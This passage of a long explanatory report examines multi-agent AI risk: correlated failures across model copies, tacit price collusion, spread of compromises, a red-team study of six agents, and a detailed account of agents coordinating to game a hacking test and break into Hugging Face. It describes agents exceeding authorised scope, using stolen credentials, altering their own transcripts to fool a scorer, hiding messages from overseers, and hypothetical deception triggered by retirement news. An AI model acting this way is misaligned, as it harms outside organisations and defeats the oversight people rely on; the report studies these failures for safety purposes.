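The CrowdStrike fault had the same effect on every machine that loaded the file, whereas two copies of a language model can respond differently to the same request, and they usually receive different requests. A flaw in a base model would probably show up in only a fraction of runs, so the correlation between agents' failures would be well below 1. The CrowdStrike crashes were also obvious, and they stopped the affected computers from making new mistakes, but a booking agent with a subtle fault would keep working and could make more mistakes before anyone noticed.

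### When the shared fault is deception

Every copy of a model has the same tendencies. Suppose a base model works honestly except when it learns that its developer plans to retire it, and then starts hiding its errors to look more useful. When the developer announces the retirement, most copies that read email or news come across it within days. Thousands of agents at unrelated organisations could begin to deceive people in the same week, without communicating or even having any information about one another. Deliberate coordination between copies would be a separate danger.

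This story is invented, but experiments support one part of it, that nearly every copy of a model may do the same thing in the right situation. In the tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in nearly every run, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the accounts in every run. Nobody has shown that a single event in ordinary use would put thousands of agents in such a situation at once. The studies of shared mistakes don't show this either, because they measured wrong answers, not deception.

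If a trigger of this kind exists, a clean test is weaker evidence than it appears to be. The rule of three assumes independent runs. When runs are correlated, *N* of them give only as much information about the average failure rate as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 runs are worth about ten. A developer would learn more by testing under many different conditions than by repeating the same test, but it would still have to think of the condition that matters.

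Using one model to check another may not catch errors that both make. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor with the same base model as the agent might accept a deceptive explanation that it would have produced itself. Comparing records from several hospitals wouldn't help much if all their agents hid the same error in the same way.

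### Would variety or a quick repair be enough?

Using several vendors can reduce the risk of many agents failing at once, but less so if their models make the same mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's incident is good evidence that vendors differ in misbehaviour, since only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. If ten vendors with unrelated models each supplied 100 of the 1,000 agents, the standard deviation would fall from about 32 failures a day to about 10. If agents from different vendors still had a correlation of 0.05, it would fall only to about 24. The results on shared mistakes suggest that vendors' models are correlated, and that the most accurate ones, which hospitals would presumably prefer, are the most alike.

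People in the same profession share errors too. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and a mistaken guideline can mislead thousands of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that 1,000 human clerks could also have days with far more than ten failures. Agents may share more errors than people do, and they can all change at once, whereas a new guideline takes time to reach every doctor and some ignore it.

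A developer can repair a shared fault centrally, but the disruption may continue after the fix. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in little more than an hour, but TechTarget explains that this was too late for customers whose machines had already loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of its Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten. Agents that run on a developer's own servers should be easier to repair, because the developer can switch them all back to the previous model. The developer can't do this for copies of freely downloadable models that run on customers' own computers.

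A central update system can spread a fault as quickly as a repair, but developers can reduce this risk by releasing each update in stages. If only ten of the 1,000 booking agents received a new model on the first day, even a fault that broke all ten would cause no more failures than occur on an average day. Staging works when the fault appears soon after the update, but it gives little protection against a tendency that stays hidden until a particular event, because by then every agent may have the new model.

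## What can go wrong between agents that are each safe alone?

Agents that share a flaw can all fail on the same day, even if they never interact. When agents do interact, one that works well alone may cause harm because of how the others respond to it. Suppose patients' agents start booking each scan at three hospitals and later cancelling two of the bookings. The hospitals' agents see more cancellations, so they overbook. Waiting rooms fill up, and the patients' agents respond by booking at five hospitals. Patients end up waiting longer, even though each agent does what its patient or hospital wants and a test of any one agent would find nothing wrong.

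Agents that affect one another form a *multi-agent system*, whether or not they share a principal. The longer waits are part of *C* in the earlier formula, the harm that arises only because several instances are running.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest classification of such failures. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, and sorts the remaining failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

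*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, which they gave as the Indian convention. When the two met in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with two for copies without this training. Either driver would have been safe among others trained like it. The agents had no chance to agree on a side, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between models to solve many problems of this kind.

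*Conflict* here means that agents with different goals reach an outcome where at least one of them could have done better without making any other worse off. Wars and overfishing are both examples. In a test called GovSim, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In another experiment, AI agents controlled eight simulated countries, and all five of the tested models escalated disputes in some form, even when peaceful options were available.

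*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as two shops agreeing to keep prices high. General progress in AI should reduce miscoordination, but it could make conflict and collusion worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its principal's interests at others' expense.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

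| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs and has a reason to hide it | A trading program learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small errors or changes grow as they pass between agents | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, a model's score on questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
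| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour agents that gain at others' expense | Over simulated generations, Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time and Gemini agents often less than 60% |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another amplify a disturbance | US share prices crashed and recovered within minutes in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on promises, or they make threats that nobody can withdraw | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership was incapacitated |
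| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound that one termite could not |
| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents gives attackers new opportunities | Two models together completed a harmful coding task in 43% of attempts, and either one alone in under 3% |

The evidence for some of these examples is much stronger than for others. The researchers ran the rewriting test themselves on 100 articles. They asked for versions in different styles, such as one for teenagers, so some of the lost accuracy may be detail that a shorter or simpler article would reasonably omit. They call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and they knew of no case of it among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. They wrote this in February 2025, before hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

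Another of their experiments supports the idea that contact between agents can bring out behaviour that other tests miss. They asked a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a person. But they had first trained the model on 120 invented documents that described this kind of manipulation. This shows that a model can behave differently towards another AI than towards a person, but not how often ordinary models do.

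### Responses that feed on each other

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the prices and worked out the programs' rules. One program always set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other always set its price about 27% above. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by almost 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in the 52nd round, and the asking price did reach about $24 million. Either program would have kept its price stable if its competitor's price had stayed the same.

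This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output returns as part of its input. If each round multiplies a disturbance by less than one, the disturbance shrinks and the loop is harmless. If the factor is above one, the disturbance grows until something interrupts it. The factor depends on both agents, so a developer can't find it by studying only one of them.

The best-known case with serious consequences is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous that afternoon when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set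 to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

High-frequency traders, which use automated programs to buy and sell within moments, bought many of these contracts at first. They didn't want to hold them for long, so they began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This added a lot of volume but little real demand. The investor's program was set to sell faster when volume rose, so it sped up even though prices were already falling.

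The exchange's software then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had paused or withdrawn. Some trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000 before prices returned to normal, mostly within half an hour.

Hammond and colleagues note that later research concluded the high-frequency programs did not cause the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. A person had chosen to sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit. The crash is still an example of feedback, in which both the selling program and the programs that passed the contracts around followed their instructions.

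Language models played no part in 2010. They are slower than trading programs and can interpret a situation, so an agent might notice that a price makes no sense and stop. But an agent with general-purpose tools can react to far more than prices. The patients' agents from the earlier example would respond to waiting times, news reports and each other's bookings, creating a feedback loop that nobody had designed.

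### High prices without an agreement

Collusion between people usually leaves evidence, such as a meeting or an email. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating. They simulated a market in which competing sellers each used a method called Q-learning. Each program tried out prices, estimated the long-run profit from each given what everyone had charged in the previous round, and gradually settled on the prices with the highest estimates. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they consistently learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition.

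High prices alone might only mean that the programs had not discovered the benefit of undercutting a rival. To check this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival responded by cutting too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, which removes the reason to make them. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

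The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take centuries, unless its supplier had trained the program in a simulation first. Language models remove much of this limitation because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pricing agents based on language models in a similar simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes to the instructions, which a shop owner would probably consider harmless, substantially affected how high the prices went. The researchers found that the agents' concern about starting a price war contributed to the higher prices.

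There is some evidence from a real market, which is messier than either simulation. Pricing software became common at German petrol stations in 2017. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, found that adopting it raised profit margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and by 28% in markets with exactly two stations. In the two-station markets, margins rose only if both stations had adopted the software. If the programs had just been better at predicting demand, one adopter should have gained on its own. The researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

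This is one of the clearest cases of a harm that testing a single agent would miss. A developer could watch one pricing agent for months and find that it obeys the law and makes money for its owner, yet have no way of knowing what it would do when competing with another agent of the same kind. The harm to each customer is small, but it affects everybody who buys petrol, and it could continue for years because nothing appears to be broken.

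### How a compromise spreads

An agent that reads messages from other agents can also pick up a harmful instruction and pass it on. As with a disease, whether this becomes an outbreak depends on two numbers.

Suppose a compromised booking agent contacts 20 other agents, and each has a 4% chance of succumbing and doing the same in turn. On average, one case causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new cases. Those cause 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The expected total, including the first case, is

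1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

So the spread dies out after about five cases. If each compromised agent instead contacts 50 others, one case causes 50 × 0.04 = 2 new cases, and the number of new cases doubles at each step. The 20th step alone would add more than a million cases, if that many agents were left to reach. Roughly one such outbreak in five would still die out early by chance. The threshold is 25 contacts, at which each case causes an average of one more.

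The agents in these two scenarios are equally resistant. A developer who tested one agent could estimate the 4% but not the number of contacts, because that depends on how thousands of other people have connected their agents. Making each agent more resistant would still help. If the developer reduced the 4% to 1%, an outbreak with 50 contacts per agent would end after an average of two cases.

Shared base models complicate the calculation. An average of 4% could mean that every agent has a small chance of succumbing, or that one vendor's agents, 4% of the total, always succumb and the rest never do. If that vendor's agents mostly deal with each other, for example because a hospital group has bought them for all its departments, nearly all of the 20 contacts could succumb. The outbreak would spread very fast within the group and stop at its edge.

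Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which harmful content spread between language-model agents. In the largest, one manipulated image spread through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, as we would expect if the number of affected agents multiplied at each step. The experiment shows that such spread is possible, but real agents vary in design, and their owners may notice a problem and switch them off. Nobody has published good estimates of how many other agents an agent in ordinary use contacts, or how likely it is to succumb.

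### Six agents and twenty researchers

The experiments described so far each isolate one mechanism. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues took a less controlled approach in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym booking. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, long-term memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. It could run any command on its computer and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

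The study reports eleven cases in detail. The last column of the table gives an interpretation, based on the published accounts, of whether each behaviour needed a second agent.

| Case | What happened | Second agent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate response | An agent disabled its own email program to protect an outsider's secret, but the secret stayed on the mail server | No |
| Obeying strangers | An agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and the text of nine | No |
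| Sensitive information | An agent refused to reveal a social security number, then disclosed the whole email containing it | No |
| Looping | Two agents exchanged messages for about an hour after an outsider asked them to respond to each other | Yes |
| Overload | Ten emails with large attachments disabled the mail server, and the agents hadn't warned its owner about the growing storage | No |
| Provider's values | Answers on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" | No |
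| Emotional pressure | A researcher used an agent's earlier mistake to make it delete memories and promise to leave the server | No |
| False identity | An agent accepted an outsider as its owner because of a display name, and deleted its own files | No |
| Shared knowledge | One agent taught another how to download research papers | Yes, and it was useful |
| Corrupted rules | An agent followed rules that an outsider could edit, tried to get other agents to shut down, and passed the rules on | For the spread, yes |
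| Libel | An agent sent a false accusation against a named person to its email contacts | No |

By this count, eight of the eleven cases could have happened with one agent and some badly behaved people. Those eight belong with the earlier discussion of tools and permissions. A test in a chat window would still miss these failures, but they aren't evidence about what happens when agents interact.

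The looping case included an earlier attempt to start a loop, in which a researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to compare notes in a shared channel. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with this supposed copy. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Better message labels might have prevented it, but a developer would first have to know about the problem, which doesn't arise until agents share a channel.

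The corrupted rules are a small example of contagion. After a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt the rules, Ash sent another agent a link to them and explained what they meant, though nobody had asked it to. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence a second agent without speaking to it. However, Ash refused to act on the rules about half the time, and the researcher had to reword them until it complied. In a separate attempt, a researcher asked an agent to broadcast to other agents a message containing disguised instructions. The agent decoded the instructions, identified them as harmful and refused to post the message.

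Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed, two of which show how contact between agents can make them more or less safe. In one, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they had checked it by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly stolen. If the warning had been true, the thief could have reassured them both. Having two agents added no safety because both made the same mistake, yet each took the other's agreement as extra confirmation and seemed more confident as a result.

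In the other, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told them to compare their experiences. But the researchers could not find this decision in Mira's memory files, so it might not have lasted beyond the conversation.

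The study doesn't show how common these failures are. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, for which one example is enough, and did not estimate failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. The results are therefore a poor guide to well-run systems, but probably a reasonable one to what happens when enthusiasts connect agents to a group chat. The study also had only six agents, so it provides little evidence about large populations, where an outbreak or a price spiral could grow further.

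Simulated worlds can include many more agents than that. Some companies and research groups now run them as demonstrations, letting agents trade, vote or fight over resources. Such a simulation can reveal an unexpected pattern and suggest what to test next. But its designers choose the rules, the rewards and the available actions, and they can often afford only a few runs. If one model's society collapses and another's thrives, the difference could come from the model, the instructions or chance. Researchers would need many repeated runs with varied rules to tell these apart, and some comparison with real deployments to show that the pattern matters outside the simulation.

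### Abilities that no member of the group has

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of limited agents that is much more capable than any one of them. Most safety research assumes that one company will build a single general system and can test it before release. The researchers think a "patchwork AGI" might instead form from many specialised agents that pass work to one another. It would not have been tested as a whole, because nobody would have built it as a whole.

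In their example, four agents produce a financial report. The first divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. The researchers think such arrangements make economic sense because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. Common standards for connecting agents, such as the Model Context Protocol described earlier, make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills.

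The example is less striking than the thesis. It shows a division of labour that somebody designed, and one agent with a search tool, a document reader and the ability to run code could probably write the same report. The group gained only access to tools, and a developer could have predicted that gain from a list of the tools. The strong form of the thesis requires a group to acquire general abilities that nobody could predict from its parts.

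The paper also relies on a description of individual models that soon became outdated. It says most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. As single models improve, general ability becomes less likely to appear first in a network of weak ones, and this already looks less likely than it did in 2025. The argument may still apply to strong agents, since a group of them may also be able to do more than each of its members.

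A weaker version of the claim has better support and is still concerning. In the experiment on harmful code that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was willing but not capable enough. Each seemed acceptable when tested alone. The models didn't team up on their own, since a person had to divide the work between them. Even so, a developer who certifies that a model won't complete a dangerous task can't certify what somebody will achieve by combining it with other companies' models. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, describes the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system.

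Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that there might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. They suggest monitoring which tasks a group of agents can routinely complete that no member can complete alone, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming. Their framework is about future networks rather than today's, and they do not claim that a patchwork AGI exists.

They have in mind the setting described in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by an overlapping team, where agents trade with each other faster and on a larger scale than people could directly supervise. Such an economy can arise by accident or by design, and it can be more or less *permeable*, depending on how much events inside it affect the human economy. If patients' agents bid real money for hospital appointments, the market would be fully permeable, and a price spiral could leave someone without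 a scan. If they bid with tokens that had no value elsewhere, the damage would be easier to contain. The paper predicts that a large and highly permeable economy will emerge by default, because agents are most useful when they can spend real money and use real services.

### Don't markets and institutions already do this?

Courts, contracts, competition authorities and stock exchanges exist because people with conflicting goals have to deal with one another and often do it badly. A sceptic could say that agents are new participants in this old system. If a company's pricing agent overcharges customers, the law can treat the company like any other that overcharges. Tomašev and colleagues accept much of this, since they propose well-designed markets as one way to keep groups of agents safe.

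The flash crash supports the sceptic more than people usually admit. An automatic five-second pause broke the loop, and within weeks American regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares. Speed is manageable if all the transactions go through one exchange that can stop them. It is much harder to manage in the hospital example, because no single organisation stands between all the patients' agents and all the hospitals, and none has the authority to pause them all.

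Copying causes a different problem for the many institutions that work only because people have limited time. A restaurant can accept bookings without a deposit because hardly anyone would spend an evening reserving a table at every restaurant in town. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could do this in minutes and let its user choose later. Restaurants can respond by charging a deposit, as can hospitals that take appointments, but then people without an agent, or without the money, are worse off than before. Copying also makes reputation less effective at deterring cheating. A trader who cheats will find it harder to do business next time, but an agent can return under a new name, or invent several supporters, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

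Copies may also cooperate without communicating. If two rival companies use pricing agents that run on the same model, and each agent has some reason to think so, either could reason that the other will probably reach the same conclusion. It could then expect that if it keeps prices high, its rival probably will too. Philosophers have discussed this kind of reasoning for decades in connection with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Competition law assumes that rival companies make separate decisions, which is less certain if both have delegated the decision to copies of one model.

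Opacity makes the existing rules harder to enforce. Cartel investigators look for an agreement, which tacit collusion doesn't require. Requiring agents to communicate in plain English would not fully solve the problem. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, researchers asked GPT-4 to pass hidden messages to another model in ordinary-looking text. It did so without being detected by an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, a low rate but higher than that of the weaker models they tested.

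The sceptic's case is therefore strongest in finance, where regulators keep detailed records of trades and have had decades to learn from failures. Even there, the rules for individual shares came only after the 2010 crash. Learning from failure worked then because prices recovered within the hour and the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. A hospital can also change its booking rules after a bad month, but it can't undo a delay of weeks in diagnosing a patient's tumour.

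## What did the attack on Hugging Face show about agents acting together?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, whereas the researchers in the six-agent study put their agents in contact on purpose. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

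Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report runs to 37 pages and an outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has more detail on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it using records that OpenAI let them study on its premises.

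### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, which proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as AISI did in its hacking challenge.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into in the intended way. This was unintentional, as it is hard to tell in advance which weaknesses an attacker can use. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

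Agents given impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. They all got software from the same internal service, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message on the service asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages on this improvised board, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

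Agents had been communicating through improvised channels since at least May, when one that couldn't reach a file it needed during training left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training led to the improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared service. Staff replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day the agents had a new message board.

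On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to exploit it. Within a day they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, and they downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

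### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI had not given the agents a leader. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a second agent joined with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the main coordinator, setting up projects and sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when other coordinators were running most of the attack.

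Agents that received an assignment often passed part of it on. The investigators sampled 30 runs at random, and 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the main coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even so, switching off the main coordinator would have left most of the assignments in place.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A file could have an "owner", and agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from acting. When one shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, an agent with a backup checked how the group had handled an earlier absence. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. The veto rule was a weaker check in another case, where an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went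 ahead when nobody objected.

Some conventions spread because they solved a problem. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes when the board became crowded. No other agents used the first version, but others copied the second. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, although one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

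Wijk and colleagues also found open conflicts and duplicated work among the agents, and they warn that the AI model that summarised the records for them may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Agents that risked their own task

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can't learn what happens next. In a group, it can arrange for other agents to find out. This experiment and several others could make the agent fail its own task without benefiting it.

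The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that the result would help hundreds of agents and added, "please honor commit". The first agent decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it followed through. An agent with a very large budget also hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

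The last remark suggests that the agents gave up less than the language implies. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer that the group had obtained by cheating, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, several agents crashed or ended their runs while gathering information for others.

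Wijk and colleagues list several things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone:

- The agents built easier versions of many of the test programs and placed them in shared storage.
- They obtained information about the scorer, the program that grades the answers, from agents that had already finished.
- They developed tools for altering parts of their own records.
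- They maintained shared internet access and monitoring, and eventually gained administrator control of the service that hosted the board.

The second item is the clearest, because an agent that has stopped can't use what it learns. The investigators say the difficulty of the others is hard to judge without further experiments. The list does not include the attack on Hugging Face itself. Individual agents made the main discoveries in that attack, and a persistent agent might have made several of them alone.

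Acting as a group made the attack faster and extended its reach. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding working credentials. If 300 agents search separately, about three will find them. If the agents share what they find, there is a 95% chance that all 300 will have credentials.

The agents shared information but still made a basic mistake as a group. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out the correct answer to any task. But they had read in the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer might also examine how they got the answer, and they expected to be disqualified. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past this check, although as far as the investigators know, OpenAI never ran one and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. They did abandon some other false beliefs when they saw counterexamples, including a theory about why their computers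 kept restarting. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, and nearly all the agents ran on the same model and could draw on the same paper.

### What were the agents trying to do?

The first reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, described the models as trying to steal answers from Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass. The investigators reached a different conclusion after an AI model classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

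| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

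About 60 of the agents were labeled as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it.

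Survival was not among the reasons. Agents cared about their remaining budget, but mostly because they needed it to finish their task, and some knowingly risked ending their own runs. This counts against the simple prediction that an agent with a goal will try to keep itself running. It better fits Bengio's version of the argument, in which a copy can pursue the goal after the original has gone. The agent that founded the board could stop without ending its project, because it had handed over its notes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

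The investigators also noticed no free-riding, where an agent uses the others' results but contributes nothing. Some agents described their help as "altruistic". But OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so it doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

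### Knowing that the attack was out of bounds

Agents often wrote that they were doing something their task did not allow. In the 10 to 30 transcripts investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the test. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

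Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined it. OpenAI says that messages from other agents led models away from their goal, so peer pressure may have contributed. But the agents on the board were a selected group, because they had got there by looking for ways around the rules, while most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never took part. We can't tell how much the others' example mattered without a comparison in which similar agents see the same opportunity alone.

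At least one agent declined to take part at all after it saw that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets, which it described as malicious activity. Another agent discovered that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials.

In one case, the group prevented something worse. An agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. Another agent, which had found the credentials and the weakness in Hugging Face's systems, vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

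No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the board instead. The refusal therefore gave OpenAI no warning, and it did not stop the attack. A user gets no help from a chat model that refuses a harmful request, but in a group of agents that share their discoveries, the others can continue after one refuses, as long as some agent is willing to take each step.

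### How reliable is the account?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered about 30% of the activity they wanted to study. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a set that brought the total to about 1,300 and covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

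The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7% of those examined, agents had altered parts of their own account of what they did. The alterations found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but the alterations could still mislead a person reading the transcript.

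OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company could remove any non-public information, and it let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. They admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

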